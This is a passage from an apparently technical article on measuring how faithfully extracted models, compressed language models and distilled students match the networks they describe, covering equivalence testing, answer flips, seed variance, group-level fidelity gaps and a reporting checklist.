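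A non-inferiority test checks only for a loss. Its null hypothesis, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) puts it for classifiers, is that the new method is worse by more than the margin. This test suits someone who wants to use the extract in place of the network. An equivalence test is better for explaining the network, because an extract that is much more accurate than the network also fails to match it.

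Neither test measures how often the extract and the network agree. With about 5,700 images and the same error rates, the extract with separate errors would also pass the equivalence test, but it would still disagree with the network on 21% of images.

Compressed language models can also change many answers while their accuracy barely moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that most compressed models stayed within 2 points of the original's accuracy, although up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or the reverse. Flips in the two directions roughly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on the exam benchmark MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

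Kübler and colleagues object that a fixed limit of 2 points does not account for sampling error, and that answers also flip when nothing important has changed. Running the same model again, or on different hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of answers because of rounding errors. When they ran Llama-3.1 8B with less precise attention calculations, accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002) and 9.0% of answers flipped. The 90% interval for the loss is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the altered model is significantly less accurate than the original but still equivalent within 2 points. Another compressed version had no measurable loss but flipped 8.7% of answers. Kübler and colleagues see no accuracy problem there, which is reasonable for a model meant for use. It would have a fidelity problem as an explanation of the original, though, because 8.7% is well above the rate from rerunning.

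The margin needs a reason. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of gastrointestinal images, set a margin of 3 points before its main analysis because an endoscopist reviews the system's outputs. It also reports the smallest margin at which the classifiers would pass, so readers can apply their own margin. In the image example, the smallest passing margin would be 1.5 points with shared errors and 3.4 with separate ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) chose a margin of 0.005 in AUC, partly because results vary by about that much between training runs.

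The network's lead over a simple model is a useful guide when choosing the margin for an extract. Craven and Shavlik's protein-coding network beat the better ordinary tree by 3.2 points, so with a margin of 3 points, an extract could lose nearly all of that lead and still pass.

### Ways to shrink a gap without a better explanation

Several choices can shrink a gap without making the extract a better description of the network. The table gives examples of five.

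| Choice | Published example |
|---|---|
| Retrained head | With five concepts, Mutahar and Miller's frozen head scored 20% or less on its worst bird task, while their retrained trees stayed above 50%. |
| Residual path | Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid cut the CIFAR-100 gap from 18.1 points to 2.1 using the same concepts. |
| More concepts | As Schmalwasser and colleagues added random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. |
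| Easy task | With the same 4-bit compression, Dutta and colleagues found 8% to 16% flips on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test. |
| Weak network | Yuksekgonul and colleagues' 58.8% bird bottleneck is 2.4 points behind their network, but 17.9 behind the 76.7% that Oikarinen and colleagues report for a ResNet-18 from the same collection. |

Picking the extract with the best test score can make a gap look smaller than it is, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose researchers build ten extracts, each with a true accuracy of 89%, test them on the same 1,000 images and report the best score. If the extracts' errors were independent, that score would be about 1.5 points too high on average, enough to make a 1-point loss look like a gain. Anthropic's researchers made a similar selection when they tested attribution graphs at the layer with the largest effect. Kantamneni and colleagues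 chose their probes on validation data instead.

A single training run can mislead too, because results vary with the random starting point, or seed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) re-examined a comparison of two training methods whose average AUCs differed by less than 0.006. With two runs of each method, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. The paper's simulations suggest that the test had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. To reach 80%, it would have needed 12 runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal.

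More test data can't replace more runs. If σ² is the variance between runs and *v* the variance due to the choice of test examples, then with *n* runs of each method, each on fresh test examples:

```
Variance of the difference = (σ² + v)/n for one method + (σ² + v)/n for the other
```

A larger test set reduces only *v*. A claim about one network and one extract doesn't require retraining, but a claim about an extraction method should be tested on several networks, with several extractions from each.

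### Distilled students that disagree with their teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. This resembles fitting a decision tree to a network's outputs, but the student doesn't have to be readable, so distillation shows how closely one model can imitate another without that constraint.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave student networks the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. When a small teacher was trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, students agreed with it on over 99% of test images. With larger networks on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic training images. With few synthetic images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. More synthetic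 images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's.

Stanton and colleagues trained students to imitate an ensemble of five networks, and the best student agreed with this teacher on 86% of images. They also trained control students to imitate a different, independently trained teacher. These controls often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did, so most of the agreement came from both networks being good at the task.

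The main obstacle was that ordinary training from a random start didn't find a matching set of weights, even though one existed. In a simplified test on CIFAR-100, students matched their teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Students whose starting weights were a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's reached nearly 100%.

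Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) later made the controls stricter in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained over 4,000 models and added a control whose "teacher" gives every class the same probability. On photographs of house numbers, distilled students disagreed with one teacher on 4.2% of images, compared with 4.5% for independently trained networks and 4.2% for the best of these controls. The controls were also the most accurate, so the gain in accuracy didn't require knowledge from the teacher. Results varied with the teacher's seed. Distillation clearly increased similarity to one of three teachers, but had little or no reliable effect for another.

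Distillation had a larger effect on a harder image data set when the teacher had trained on artificially altered images. Disagreement fell from 19.6% to 13.6%, and agreement rose most on the teacher's mistakes, by about 12 points. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety concern because students may inherit harmful errors. An explanation, however, should reproduce the network's errors. Accurate networks already agree on most images that the teacher gets right, which may partly explain why agreement rose less on those images.

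Researchers disagree about whether a student network that imitates its teacher more closely also performs better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between agreement and the benefit of distillation when student and teacher had the same architecture, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation.

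### Lower fidelity for some groups

Average agreement can hide poor agreement for particular groups of people. In the earlier fairwashing example, the surrogate's agreement averaged 92%, but it was 100% for one group and 84% for the other. Reporting agreement by group would have shown this difference.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences in explanations that were not designed to mislead. They tested decision trees, additive models (which add up a separate curve for each feature) and LIME, which fits a new linear model around each prediction. The table shows how many percentage points below the average agreement with a neural network fell for the worst-served group.

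| Data set | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the differences are small, but on the bar-exam data every method was much less faithful for at least one group. The group with the least faithful explanations isn't always a minority. On the income data, LIME's agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. Together with the 6.9-point shortfall, this implies that the sex with lower agreement made up about two-thirds of the data.

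The size of the gap also depends on the measure. For trees that explained a logistic regression on the intensive-care data, agreement with the model differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but AUC differed by 8.1. When one outcome is rare, a tree can agree with the model on most patients and still rank them by risk quite differently.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a link to fairness audits. If an explanation's error is its prediction minus the model's, then

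```
(difference between groups in the explanation) − (difference between groups in the model)
    = (average error in one group) − (average error in the other)
```

In the fairwashing example, the average error is 16 points for the disadvantaged group and zero for the other, so the surrogate understates the gap between the groups by 16 points. Errors that cancel out within each group don't distort the comparison between groups, even if agreement is low. An auditor therefore needs both the agreement and the average error for each group.

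Retraining helped only in some cases. When the model was a neural network, giving more weight to LIME's badly fitted examples reduced the differences on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in the trees' training data did not consistently help and made one case considerably worse.

Small groups also need confidence intervals. If agreement is 85% in a group of 50 people, the 95% interval is about ±10 points.

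### A reporting checklist

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, proposes that every paper on distillation include a statement of what the student preserved, what it lost and why the remaining losses are acceptable. A similar statement for an extracted representation could cover the following:

1. Whether the aim is to replace the network or explain it, and the margin chosen before the final test, with the reason for it.
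2. The accuracy of the network, the extract and a simple baseline on the same held-out data, along with the chance level.
3. The number of examples that both get right, only the network gets right, only the extract gets right and both get wrong, and how often they give the same wrong label. Readers can calculate the accuracy gap, its interval and agreement from these counts.
4. For language models, the original, spliced and deletion losses, the method of deletion, and the KL divergence.
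5. Agreement for two controls, a rerun of the network and an extract fitted to a different network.
6. Whether the head was frozen or retrained, whether a residual path was present, and how many concepts or features the extract uses and how many the reader sees.
7. The number of networks and extraction runs, the variation between them, and which data the researchers used to choose the reported version.
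8. Agreement and average error for each relevant group, with group sizes.
9. Known losses, and why they are acceptable for the stated aim.
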